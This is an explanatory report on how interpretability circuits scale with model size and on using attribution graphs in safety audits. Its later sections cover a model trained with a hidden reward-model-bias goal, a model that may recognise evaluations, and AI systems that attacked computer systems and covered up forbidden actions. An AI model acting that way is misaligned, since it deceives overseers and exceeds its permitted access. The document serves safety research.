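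Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.9 for years. This is only modest evidence that circuits grow more complicated with size, because it comes from a handful of models and a larger model has more heads and MLPs to choose from. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, could well show different trends.

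### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose a task that small models fail. They studied how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, answers four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the accuracy of models of three sizes, scored on either the letter of the answer or its text. Guessing would give 25%.

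| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to the right letters, so studying that model could not have revealed the circuit for doing so. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears only in larger models because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, rather than because it is hard to learn.

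They used the same methods as the studies of small models: measuring each component's direct effect on the logits, examining attention patterns, and activation patching. Just 45 components, 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The main heads seem to work in three steps:

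1. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct answer to the last position in the prompt.
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information as a query and attend to the matching letter.
3. The same heads copy that letter to the output.

The attention patterns show that the final heads attend to the letters themselves. This rules out a different mechanism suggested by induction heads in small models, in which the model attaches each letter to the answer text that follows it and then looks up that text.

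Haiku's attribution graph for the question about the Second World War held attention fixed, so it did not explain how the model found the right option. The older method explained much of that step in a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers who use small-model methods on a large model can therefore get a result that looks like a small-model circuit.

However, the circuit covers only the end of the computation and doesn't explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. The analysis also used only six subjects on which the model did particularly well.

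They then asked how the correct-letter heads match an answer to its letter. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list. If so, the compressed heads should work equally well with other labels. With random capital letters in place of A to D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the whole model did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions therefore partly represent position in a list and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. Finding the important heads scaled well to a large model, but finding out what they represent remained difficult.

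### Features shared between languages

Larger models may reuse the same features in more contexts, as well as adding more separate pathways. Lindsey and colleagues studied this by asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each graph had features for opposites, smallness and the language of the prompt. The groups shared between languages contained 27 features, of which 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 of the 27 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so comparing the graphs alone would have made the computations look much less similar.

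The researchers could change each part separately:

- When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. This required about four times the features' normal strength.
- When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- When they replaced the language features, it gave the same answer in the new language.

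English still has a special role, because the shared features for "large" often affect English words more directly than words in other languages. The "opposite" features work partly by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the graphs leave out.

To compare models, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on their translations. They measured the overlap between each pair of languages by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller, less capable model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script.

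Haiku therefore seems to use more general representations than the smaller model, a kind of simplicity that cannot be seen by counting the nodes in a single graph. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training and each needs its own transcoder. A larger transcoder tends to learn narrower features, which would probably reduce the measured overlap.

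### Later evidence on size

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a model's size often affects how reliably a mechanism works rather than whether it exists. Gemma-2 2B reaches the answer "Austin" by the same kinds of route as Haiku, and Anthropic's 18-layer research model adds with the same kinds of features, but less precisely. Among later Claude models, swapping the intermediate entity in a two-hop question redirected the answer more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in Haiku 4.5.

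Planning and line breaking vary less regularly with model size. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use the line break to plan a rhyme, though the smaller Gemma 3 27B did. It is therefore reasonable to hypothesize that a circuit found in one model also exists in another, but size alone is a poor guide to whether it does.

### Why large models may use more pathways

Production models learn from much more varied data than toy models do. This variety favours rules that are useful in many contexts, such as the addition mechanisms that Haiku reuses for citations and Llama-3.1-8B reuses for calculations with months. But parallel pathways can develop without varied data, since networks trained only on modular addition also spread the answer over several frequencies.

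Varied training also makes many tasks share one network. For example, two of GPT-2 small's induction heads belong to both the name circuit and the year circuit. In Haiku, extra features make the model continue past the intermediate result in "(4 + 5) * 3", and a network that only added two numbers would not need them. Sharing can therefore add pathways, but these examples don't show how much of the overall complexity it causes. Researchers could measure this by training identical networks, one on a single task and the other on many, then comparing their circuits for the shared task.

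Spare capacity could matter too, because a model with more parts than it needs can keep redundant ones. The larger Pythia models used more components for the four tasks without performing better. GPT-2 provides more direct evidence, since it still predicted text almost as well after fine-tuning removed nearly all its attention links. But widening OpenAI's sparse models while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made their circuits simpler, so extra width alone does not complicate circuits. The number of connections a model can use may therefore matter more than its size, which would also help explain why the dense model in OpenAI's comparison had larger circuits than the sparse one.

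Training may also end while several solutions still coexist. The toy models for modular addition and two-hop facts both relied on memorised answers for a long time before a general circuit replaced them. If training of production models stopped at a similar stage, further training should simplify their circuits.

So far, language models give this idea little support. The name algorithm in Pythia stayed much the same long after it formed, and circuit sizes followed no clear pattern over time. Training OpenAI's sparse models for longer generally made their circuits larger. A shortcut such as the one from Dallas to Austin might still disappear with enough training, or it might survive because it keeps helping the model predict common text.

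### Small-model circuits as hypotheses

If circuits carry over only in part, their main use in large models is to suggest what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that simpler tools such as probes may be enough to test a specific hypothesis, so the hard part is often thinking of the right one. They say that when their graphs work, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, although testing that understanding takes longer.

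The idea of induction heads, for example, came from small models. But a similar idea failed to explain how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, and researchers studying line breaking needed an attribution graph to find the right quantities.

testingthewaters, the pseudonymous writer of *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), makes a related point about which texts researchers use. The post says that explanations are most valuable when they predict what a model will do in new situations, and proposes testing them on nonsense text, on patterns that appear only in the prompt, and on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Haiku's refusal of the scrambled request about passwords shows why this matters, since a safety test would include such inputs and the attribution graph could not explain the refusal.

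### Finding a hidden goal

Safety audits are a harder test for these methods, because auditors may not know what kind of problem to look for. Lindsey and colleagues tried attribution graphs on a model with a known problem. Other researchers had trained it to satisfy the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured poems followed by an extra rhyme about the poem, and another favoured recipes with chocolate.

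The graph for the extra rhyme included features that represent these biases. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In another conversation, the model listed law schools and then usually reminded the user to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced the emergency services reminders from 42% of answers to 6%, and the voting reminders from 56% to 0%.

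When the model recommended chocolate for soup, the graph again contained parallel routes. The strongest routes came from ordinary recipe features and bypassed the bias features, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who found only the strongest routes would have missed the answer's connection to the hidden goal.

The bias features were active throughout the model's conversations with users, even when the biases were irrelevant. This could help auditors notice such a goal. But the researchers already knew the goal, so although the experiment shows that graphs can explain a known problem, it doesn't show that auditors could use them to discover one.

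### What it means to find nothing

Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards believing that a model is safe, because their method could easily have missed it. If $p$ is the probability that a model is dangerous before an audit and $d$ is the chance that the audit detects a real danger, then the probability after finding nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

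This assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. With an invented starting probability of 20%, the results are:

| Chance of detecting a real danger | Probability of danger after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 95% | 1% |

An audit that usually misses problems barely changes the estimate. Even the more optimistic case depends on knowing the detection rate, which researchers can estimate only from known problems. Those may be easier to find than the ones that matter most.

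### Full reverse engineering or practical tools

One response is to try to understand models much more completely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that many of the risks of generative AI come from its opacity. If researchers cannot see a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, and they struggle to gather convincing evidence that a risk exists. *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the further hope that researchers could find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them.

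The production cases show how far off full reverse engineering is. Lindsey and colleagues say that even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms, and that their most consistent finding was how complex those mechanisms are, even in simple contexts. They also expect better tools to replace cross-layer transcoders, so the current limits of attribution graphs do not show that full reverse engineering is impossible.

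Neel Nanda's study of modular addition is a standard example of full reverse engineering, but he has moved away from that research strategy. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to solving safety problems directly. The team now chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the aim as making progress on testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems in today's models.

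The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, which could mean either that it was well aligned or that it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers therefore altered its activations to make it less aware of being evaluated. They had to find directions in the activations that represent evaluation, but did not need to trace the whole circuit that uses them.

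Focusing on practical results can lead researchers to pass over useful basic work, because it is difficult to predict which discoveries will prove useful. Work on toy models produced the idea of superposition long before researchers applied it to a production model using transcoders. A team that requires results on current safety problems might not have started that work. But researchers who aim for complete understanding can continue for years without showing whether their work makes any model safer.

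### Model audits in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction too, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into components. Over the past year, it has turned to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

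Lindsey gives two reasons that concern audits. First, models increasingly work out answers without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can do much more of this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

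The tools Anthropic highlights for auditing models mostly read activations instead of tracing circuits. Researchers gave text descriptions from natural language autoencoders to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the cause of its behaviour more effectively than comparison agents did. Attribution graphs do not seem to have become a routine part of such audits.

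Investigators still need causal tracing, because they have to intervene on a model's representation of a test or a forbidden action to find out whether it affected what the model did. Attribution graphs could help them choose which features to change, at least on prompts where the transcoder captures enough of the computation.
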